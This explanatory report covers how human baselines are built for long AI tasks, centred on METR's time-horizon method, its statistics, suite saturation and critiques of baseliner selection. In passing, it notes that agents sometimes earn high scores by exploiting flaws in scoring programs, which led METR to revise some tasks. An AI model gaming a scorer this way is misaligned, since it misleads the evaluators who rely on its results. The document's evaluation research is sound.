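# Human baselines for long AI tasks: how AI is compared with experts over hours, days and weeks

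## What a human baseline is and what makes one credible

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task. Evaluators, the researchers who test what AI systems can do, compare it with an AI system's performance on the same task. Most of their tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A growing number of benchmarks test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The longest tasks in these benchmarks would take a skilled professional days or weeks.

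A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model's score of 60% on a benchmark does not, by itself, show what the result means for real-world risk. They also give two invented results as models for report-writers. In one, science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the other, specialists with doctorates average 62% on a biology test. A model that scored 60% would match the undergraduates on the first test and come close to the specialists on the second.

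When Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not much else. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added published expert scores to that comparison. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Most benchmark papers still lack a human baseline. Of those covered in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 presented one and 305 did not.

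### Timed attempts and equal budgets

Evaluators get their human numbers in two basic ways. In a timed attempt, a person works until the task is done and the evaluator records how long it took. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the example of a task in which someone must write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from samples. It took people 56 minutes. That figure is the task's human time: how long a skilled person takes, or would take by someone's estimate, to complete it. The AI agent then tries the task and either succeeds or fails. Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they use human time to calculate a model's time horizon, the human time of tasks at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. (The agent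 itself is typically several times faster than the person. The horizon measures how hard the task is and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs.)

The alternative is an equal-budget comparison, in which people and AI agents get the same task and the same limit of time or computing, and the evaluator compares their scores. METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, works this way for its human participants. One problem is to write a program for a graphics processor that performs a certain calculation as fast as possible. A faster version may always exist, so METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could. The average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the target for an AI agent. Contests with expert researchers mostly take the equal-budget form because open-ended research rarely has the clear end point that a timed attempt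 needs, and an equal-budget comparison needs only a scale on which higher scores are better.

Baseliners are people whom evaluators pay to attempt a task so that the result can serve as a human baseline. Where nobody has timed a person, evaluators use an estimated time, which is an expert's or a model's judgement of how long the task would take. Uplift, by contrast, is the change in people's speed or output when they may use AI, compared with when they may not. Researchers measure it with trials in which the same kind of worker does some tasks with AI and some without.

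Human baselines measure time in working hours, so a day is 8 hours and a week is 40. METR counts a month as 167 hours, about a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The hours also have to belong to one connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task is more like repairing a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

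### What depends on the comparison

Most of this work is motivated by the question of whether AI could replace expert labour. Evaluators watch AI research most closely, because systems that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of their own successors. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a system that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk in their safety rules. To tell whether a model has reached that point, evaluators need to know what a junior AI researcher can do.

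*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research problems, under equal limits on computing and time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing needed to reach the same score. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution, the median date for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

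So a prominent forecast can shift by a year and a half depending on how two or three people per problem spent a working week's worth of computing, and on which measure of human performance the forecast uses. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the experts' and ignored how much computing each side had used, they no longer found an acceleration. The models' results doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period from 2023.

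### What makes a baseline credible

Complaints about weak human baselines predate AI agents. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) reviewed well-known claims that software had surpassed people. For some language tests, they could not find out how many people had taken part, how the researchers had recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim of better-than-human image recognition was based on a comparison with a single person.

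The problem remained three years later. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm statements about the gap between people and AI. Samples were often too small, and they recommend that researchers calculate beforehand how many people they need to detect a difference of the size they care about. Some evaluators saved money by giving people a shortened or altered version of the test, which makes the results harder to compare. Some developers reported that a model was "above human average" without specifying which humans they had compared it with.

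The choice of which humans to test is probably the largest question in designing a baseline. "Expert" may mean anyone with a relevant degree or one of the few people who work on exactly this problem. Familiarity with the project matters as well as skill. Most baseliners are low-context workers, capable people who are new to the project, as a contractor or a new employee would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some small repairs to METR's own software, one repair took a contractor 81 minutes and the regular maintainer 5, though both did it correctly. An AI agent that needed the equivalent of half an hour would look fast compared with the contractor but very slow compared with the maintainer. The evaluators' own staff make poor substitutes because they know the test, and Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team at all.

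Having few human attempts is a particular problem for long tasks, because people's results on them vary a great deal. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business problems, has two human attempts per task. The AI system trailed the stronger attempt on most tasks but scored at or below both on only three, so whether it had reached "human level" depends heavily on which person it is compared with. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt on each problem, which is a sensible way to set a high standard. But the best of two attempts is on average lower than the best of ten, so the standard rises with the number of experts an evaluator can find.

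The working conditions should also match, or differ for a stated reason. METR generally gives its baseliners the same instructions, tools and software environment as the agents. AI assistance is now the hard case. On most of its timed tasks, METR disqualified attempts in which the person had used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed such tools in RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this may have raised the human scores. In *AppSci-Bench*, people could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the same Claude Opus 4.8 model as the AI system they were compared with. Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides an identical AI programmer to carry out their experiments but forbade the experts any AI help in designing them. None of these choices is wrong, but they measure different things. Banning AI tools shows what people can do unaided, while allowing them shows what a professional would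 produce today and makes the comparison one between an AI system alone and a person with an AI system.

Identical conditions can still be unfair, because people tire and forget in ways that software does not. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check whether the task is clear and bearable. Conditions can also differ unintentionally. In Reed and colleagues' chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the experts on one virology test had faced a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues note this difference beside the chart. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% in the harder format, though the two sets of questions also differed slightly.

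The motivation of the human participants is easier to overlook. Evaluators use careful prompts and repeated runs to get the best out of a model, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for the same effort on the human side, with enough time, proper tools and a reason to try hard. Bored or hurried people perform below their ability, which makes the AI system look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is. METR had this problem even though it used experienced professionals and paid cash bonuses. Its payments rewarded success and speed, which also gave people a reason to guess quickly or to leave a hard task for one with better expected earnings. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their own baseliners as if they were an AI model, it was about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low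 and attribute it more to the payment scheme than to ability.

Finally, the AI and the humans need to be scored the same way, and when people do the scoring, the results also depend on the scorers' competence. METR had people grade the software repairs by hand. Grades from different maintainers correlated at 88 to 91%, while those from contractors correlated at only 50 to 60%.

### What the STREAM standard requires

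A reader can check these things only if the evaluator reports them. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 outside experts, is a list of 28 things that an AI developer should disclose when it publishes test results alongside a new model. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but its authors expect much of it to carry over to other fields, including tests of whether AI can improve itself. For each item a developer can earn partial or full credit. The items on human comparison are these:

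| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | Method of recruitment and any likely bias in it |
| Their results | Summary statistics | Margin of uncertainty, reason for the choice of statistic, and any important difference between the human test and the AI test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
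| No human baseline | Reason for its absence, and another way to interpret the score | Evidence for that reason, and a defence of the substitute with its main uncertainties |

The last row matters for long tasks, where a developer may have a good reason for not testing people. McCaslin and colleagues accept two reasons: high cost, and results so far above expert level that a human comparison would be uninformative. They are warier of the common practice of comparing a model with an earlier one instead. If each new model is only a little better than the last, every step looks harmless while the absolute level of performance rises. They acknowledge that their standard grades how a baseline is reported, not how good it is. A developer could therefore earn full marks by describing a bad baseline in full.

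### Why length strains every item

All of this is manageable when a task takes an hour. As tasks grow longer, fewer people can do them, and those who can are harder to recruit. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

Matching the conditions also gets harder as tasks get longer. An evaluator can write self-contained instructions for an afternoon's work, but METR (2026) notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, which its own tasks don't involve. METR records its baseliners' screens and reviews the recordings to catch cheating, which takes much more work for a month-long task than for a morning's. Baseliners also have to stay motivated for weeks. Scoring is harder too, because realistic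 long tasks often have success criteria too complex to check automatically.

People also fail long tasks more often. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. A failed attempt shows only that the person would have needed more time, if they could have done the task at all. Yet evaluators now need long tasks, because the short ones are close to saturation, when the best systems solve nearly everything and a test no longer shows how capable they are. Since May 2026, METR has warned alongside its published time horizons that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks.

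## Timing people to measure how hard a task is

METR calculates time horizons from tasks that people have been timed attempting. Most of these tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which Rein and colleagues at METR published in 2025. It has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to more than eight hours. METR collected 563 baselines for them, totalling over 1,500 hours of work. Kwa and colleagues calculated the first time horizons from 97 of the HCAST tasks, the eight-hour problems of RE-Bench and 66 questions that take people 30 seconds or less.

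### Building the tasks

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and a person can do the whole task by typing commands. The easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take about a minute. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, with a target of 30 times the original speed. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of these, which is to repair the controller of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

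Before METR uses a task, someone has to complete it at least once, which confirms that the instructions are sufficient. METR's own staff did many of these trial runs, which don't count as baselines. METR also groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, because a model that can do one task in a family can usually do the others.

Kwa and colleagues wanted tasks that resemble useful work and that a professional with a few years' experience could do, whereas many benchmark builders collect the hardest problems they can find. Every task also needs automatic scoring, which rules out much real work. The tasks involve no collaboration, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the surroundings seldom change unless the person changes them. Even with these simplifications, making or finding suitable tasks cost METR more than timing people on them, HCAST's lead author, David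 Rein, said in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026).

Kwa and colleagues needed the 66 tiny questions to extend their measurements back to 2019, because models from before 2023 could do almost none of the longer tasks. In a typical question, people pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes them about three seconds. METR staff answered these questions on a purpose-built website because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds of delay, far more than a two-second task takes.

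### Finding and paying the baseliners

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Researchers match them to tasks by hand, based on what each person seems to know. The researchers can get this wrong, and Rein gives the example of someone who works in the right field but has never used the one tool the task depends on. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the baseliners are a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and the choice of people does affect the result.

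On each task, the baseliner tries to reach a target score as quickly as possible while METR records the screen and sound. METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, plus bonuses for success and speed. Rein put the total cost of HCAST's baselines between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people had spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the 50 recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time refreshing their memory, for instance on how to redirect a network connection. So the time a person takes on a short task partly reflects reading speed, and the time on any task includes looking up things that an AI model may already know.

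People succeeded much less often on longer tasks. They got 236 of 249 attempts at the tiny questions right (95%), although Kwa and colleagues had first removed any question that more than one person failed. Of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in the study, 286 (62%) ended in a success that METR could use. On the longer tasks the rate was often below half, which is why the baseliners' own horizon was only about an hour and a half.

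### Turning attempts into one number

METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It excludes failed attempts, which is a disputed choice. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean because someone is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it, and an ordinary average would give the slow person too much influence. They also found that the geometric mean predicts the performance of AI models better. METR noted in January 2026 that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. A two-hour horizon would then become two and a half hours with no change in the AI system.

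The resulting number is still rough. In a later analysis of its own data, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts take between a third of the task's true length and three times that length. A task that really takes two hours could be timed at 40 minutes or six hours in a single attempt. Four successful attempts would narrow the usual error to a factor of about 1.6 if the errors are independent, as the analysis assumes, but most tasks have few baselines.

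When nobody has tried a task, or nobody has succeeded at it, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes after asking an expert. The original study used such estimates for 21 tasks, and they are much more common among the longest ones. One of these tasks, as Rein recalled it, is to find two inputs that produce the same code in a modified version of MD5, an old method for condensing any file into a short code. An expert would have to know the published attacks on MD5 and work out how to adapt them, and METR could only guess how long that would take. When METR later checked its estimates, it found that 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length.

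### Calculating the horizon

The AI agent then attempts every task several times, eight in the original study and six in more recent ones. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the agent must reach the same target as the baseliners to succeed. Reviewers also check suspicious successes, because agents sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

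With the results in hand, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from four hours to eight.

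Take an invented agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, two doublings above the horizon, so the bracket is −2. Multiplying by −0.6 gives 1.2, and exp(1.2) is about 3.32. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1 / 4.32, or about 23%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
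| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The formula also works in reverse. For an 80% chance of success, the exponential term has to equal one quarter, which puts the task 2.31 doublings below the horizon. Halving 120 minutes 2.31 times leaves about 24 minutes, so this agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. That is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. (METR's shortcut for the 80% horizon uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope would be 0.87.)

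For a real agent, h and b are unknown. METR's program estimates them separately for each model by finding the pair of values that makes the model's observed successes and failures most likely. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To get the margin of error, the program repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time on a new random sample of task families, tasks and attempts. The published interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

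The method draws on item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams, in which statisticians estimate each question's difficulty from people's answers. Kwa and colleagues instead measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so they can express a model's ability in hours rather than points on an abstract scale.

Time is a debatable measure of difficulty. Filan objected to Rein that people who know how to solve a certain kind of differential equation need about as long to do it as most people need to multiply two two-digit numbers, yet the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein answered that METR leaves out expertise on purpose. AI models could already answer doctoral-level science questions but still failed at ordinary chores with many steps. He wanted to measure something like the number of actions a task requires, and time is closer to that.

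The evidence mostly supports him. In the original study, models' average success rate fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose (R² of about 0.8). There are exceptions, though. In one task, people had to find a fact in a folder of documents. When Kwa and colleagues gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's title from the question, people's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, the question had given the title slightly wrong, and o1 had often searched for it, found nothing and guessed.

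### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are faster than people partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time at one two-hour task and fail every time at another, rather than having an even chance at each, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks it can do reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it in August 2025. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

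This unevenness is a particular problem for the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and concludes that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. When METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve, the 80% horizons mostly got longer, and some doubled. Since analysts disagree even about whether the published 80% figures are too long or too short, those figures deserve less trust than the 50% ones.

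METR warned in its January notes that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be trusted with every task shorter than two hours. Some work is only worth automating if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a manager can learn very little about that from a 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero, because no model could succeed on 99% of them. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

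The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, agents do worse on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate in real time, and counted how many each task had. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. The average HCAST or RE-Bench task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

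### The trend and the larger suite

In March 2025, METR announced that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the earliest model, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, in a later version of their paper. That version gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

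The interval for the trend is narrow, even though those for individual models are wide, because the models share the same errors. If METR happened to choose tasks that are unusually easy for AI agents, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate would barely change. Kwa and colleagues give an example starting from o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive about 4.8 years after o1. If all the horizons were really half as long, that date would slip by only 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by another 4.8 years. Even quite poor human times were therefore good enough for forecasting, as long as they were off by a similar factor for short and long tasks.

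That condition is harder to meet over short periods. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the progress in 2025 was almost all between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. A developer who happened to train a model on similar problems could have considerably changed the model's position on the chart.

METR released its second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals had confusing descriptions or scoring programs that agents could exploit. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a system built by the UK's AI Security Institute, but this made only a small difference.

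The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

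Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error, but the figures for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence that the trend held because METR reused the earliest models' old results instead of retesting them. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, so there was no single "true" trend that both versions should have matched.

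The additional long tasks did reduce the uncertainty at the top of the range. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1.

### Running out of hard tasks

Within weeks, METR (2026) reported that the larger suite was also nearly saturated. METR's horizons have no maximum, so saturation appears as a wider margin of error. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires some tasks that it mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Once the agent passes many of the longest tasks, the suite has few tasks that it mostly fails, so the upper limit of the estimate is poorly constrained.

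Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first model for which this became a serious problem. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had no task longer than about 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval was extrapolated to more than twice the length of anything METR had tested. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote at the time, as quoted by Lee. His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

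In March, METR showed how many small decisions could have a similar effect. Becker had been talking about a horizon of 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6. METR had since found that a penalty mistakenly included in its fitting program made all the curves slightly too flat, and correcting this lowered the figure to 11 hours and 59 minutes. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered it further, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that second drop came from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. A developer could have trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that Opus 4.6 was very good at this type of problem.

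Failures on easy tasks lengthened Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. The logistic curve implies that a model capable of day-long tasks should almost never do this, so fitting the curve to these failures flattened all of it. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

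Errors in the human times probably also inflate the horizons. If METR selects the tasks with the longest recorded times, it will tend to include some whose times are too long by chance. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. As a simpler check, it counted every task of more than eight hours as eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so the long horizons of early 2026 did not depend on a few tasks with greatly overestimated times. Opus 4.6 was clearly more capable than its predecessors, but METR could no longer measure the size of the improvement well.

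In May 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. Only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR described the result as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and said in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

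Some commentators took this to mean that AI had outgrown measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite was exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still had plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95%. He is right that the models still failed many of the tasks some of the time. But the 80% horizon is a weaker alternative than he suggests, because METR's curve has only two adjustable values, h and b, which set both the 50% and 80% horizons. A result on a very long task can therefore shift the 80% figure too. Estimating the horizon separately for each success rate would require a more flexible curve, and METR had already said it had too few tasks to fit one.

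To address this, METR added some tasks in its November 2026 update that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

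## How the choice and treatment of baseliners changes the result

Longer tasks will improve METR's measurements only if the human times for those tasks are reliable. Those times depend on whom METR recruits and how it treats failed attempts, and critics have challenged both. Some of the disputed choices could change a model's time horizon by a factor of two or more, though they have much less effect on how fast horizons grow.

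### Failed attempts

In an invented example, four people try a task. Three succeed, in 3, 6 and 12 hours, and the fourth stops after 10 hours without a working solution. METR would drop the failed attempt and record 6 hours, the geometric mean of the other three times (the cube root of 3 × 6 × 12), even though the fourth person worked longer than that without finishing.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include that failed attempt by treating it as evidence that the task would have taken this person more than 10 hours. The simplest version assumes that someone still working is as likely to finish in the next hour as in any other. The four people worked 31 hours in total and finished three times, so the estimated average time is 31 / 3, or about 10.3 hours.

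Only part of that increase comes from the failure. The constant-rate method produces an ordinary average, which would be 7 hours for the three successes alone. METR instead assumes that a person is as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. With that assumption and the spread between attempts that METR measured in March 2026, the estimate from all four attempts is about 7.8 hours. Counting the failure raises the estimate for this task by 30% under one method and by nearly 50% under the other.

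The effect on METR's real data is about the same size. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, and found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

Kwa and colleagues left failures out for two reasons. First, METR would have needed many more attempts than it could easily collect to learn how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. Second, many failures seemed to have little to do with the task. Some people lacked the necessary expertise. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted, and reviewers watched people abandon tasks that looked well within their ability.

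Survival analysis assumes that a baseliner who stops after 10 hours would have gone on to finish about as quickly as anyone else still working at that point. But someone without the right skills might never have finished, and a bored expert might have been ten minutes from the end. In either case, the estimate of how long the task takes can be wrong.

Leaving out failures also distorts the result, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, because it makes tasks look shorter than they are and AI models therefore look weaker. This is especially so where people fail for reasons that would also make a model fail. Suppose a task depends on a lucky guess, and the three people in ten who guess correctly finish within an hour. METR would record it as a one-hour task, and a model that usually guessed wrong would appear unable to do an hour's work. METR accepted in January that counting failures would increase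 its task lengths, and in March it listed failures among the things its statistical model did not yet handle.

### Comparing AI with people who also fail

METR counts failures by AI models but not by people. The baseliners' own success curve, which includes their failures, gives them a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. GPT-5 had passed that by August 2025.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* builds an alternative measure on this human curve. People, like AI models, become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR's baseliners succeed at half of 98-minute tasks and, on the fitted curve, 22% of 16-hour tasks. Extending the curve to a working month of 167 hours gives about 7%. Requiring a model to succeed at half of all month-long tasks to count as human-level would therefore hold it to a much higher standard than METR's baseliners meet. The paper proposes dropping the fixed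 50% threshold and finding the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people, which is where the two curves cross.

GPT-5 and the baseliners would have the same success rate, a little over a third, on tasks of about four and a half hours. GPT-5 did better on shorter tasks, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. When a model's horizon is measured as the task length at which it and the baseliners succeed equally often, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period.

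Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes on the new measure, or roughly 840,000 years. Its success rate fell with task length at almost the same rate as people's (slopes of 0.40 and 0.38), so the two lines are nearly parallel and cross very far away, if at all. The post says not to take the number literally, and then tries a stronger human baseline. If better-motivated people could do 16-hour tasks 50% of the time instead of 22%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would drop to 35.9 minutes, slightly below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

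So a modest change in how hard people try could change the result by a factor of more than ten billion. According to the post, the date at which AI overtakes people on tasks of every length is more stable. The projected date is September 2026 with the measured baseline, the end of December 2026 with the 50% baseline, and April 2027 if people succeed 80% of the time. But these dates come from fitting a small number of models with a curve that rises to infinity, and the evidence for that shape depends heavily on which models the analyst includes.

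The 22% is also doubtful. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, so few of them could have completed a 16-hour task, however skilled they were. The post is right that a fair comparison should allow for human failure, and it concludes that METR needs better baselines. Until those exist, a fixed 50% threshold is the safer choice, because the human results then determine only the length of each task, not the standard of reliability.

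### Skill and familiarity

METR says that top engineers, such as employees of the leading AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. If METR had timed those engineers instead, every task would count as shorter and every model's horizon would fall. Kwa and colleagues say their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so timing a more typical group would raise the horizons.

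Familiarity with the project has a larger measured effect. Maintainers and contractors both attempted four of the repairs to METR's own software:

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Maintainers' verdict on the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with an error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Ready to use |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | Needed changes first |
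| One half of a two-part repair, slightly altered for the contractor | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | Ready to use |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | Usable, with small flaws |

Four repairs to one piece of software are too few to give a precise ratio, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in timing. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques, and one asked what a particular data-management program was.

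The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times much better. Three models from 2024 failed the commenting task in about 30 attempts. Such models could usually do five-minute tasks, but METR's curve predicts failure on a task that takes an hour and a half. The models knew the tools well but struggled with the larger project around them, so they had trouble with the task for a different reason than the contractors.

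A horizon is therefore best read as the time a capable newcomer would need. Repairs like these that take a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, so an AI with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would not be expected to replace two hours of a maintainer's work. METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap should be smaller on those.

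### A small sample from one network

Witkin objects to how METR found its baseliners. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made about four attempts each. The original time-horizon study had roughly three successful attempts per task, probably fewer on the hard ones, and the same people appear repeatedly.

METR timed about three people per task and recruited them through professional networks, so their times may not represent those of engineers in general. A larger sample from the same networks would only give a more precise figure for an unusual group. METR's published margins of error don't cover this problem, because they are calculated as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the margins by 14%, but this accounts only for chance variation among the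 people METR recruited, not for how they differ from engineers outside its networks.

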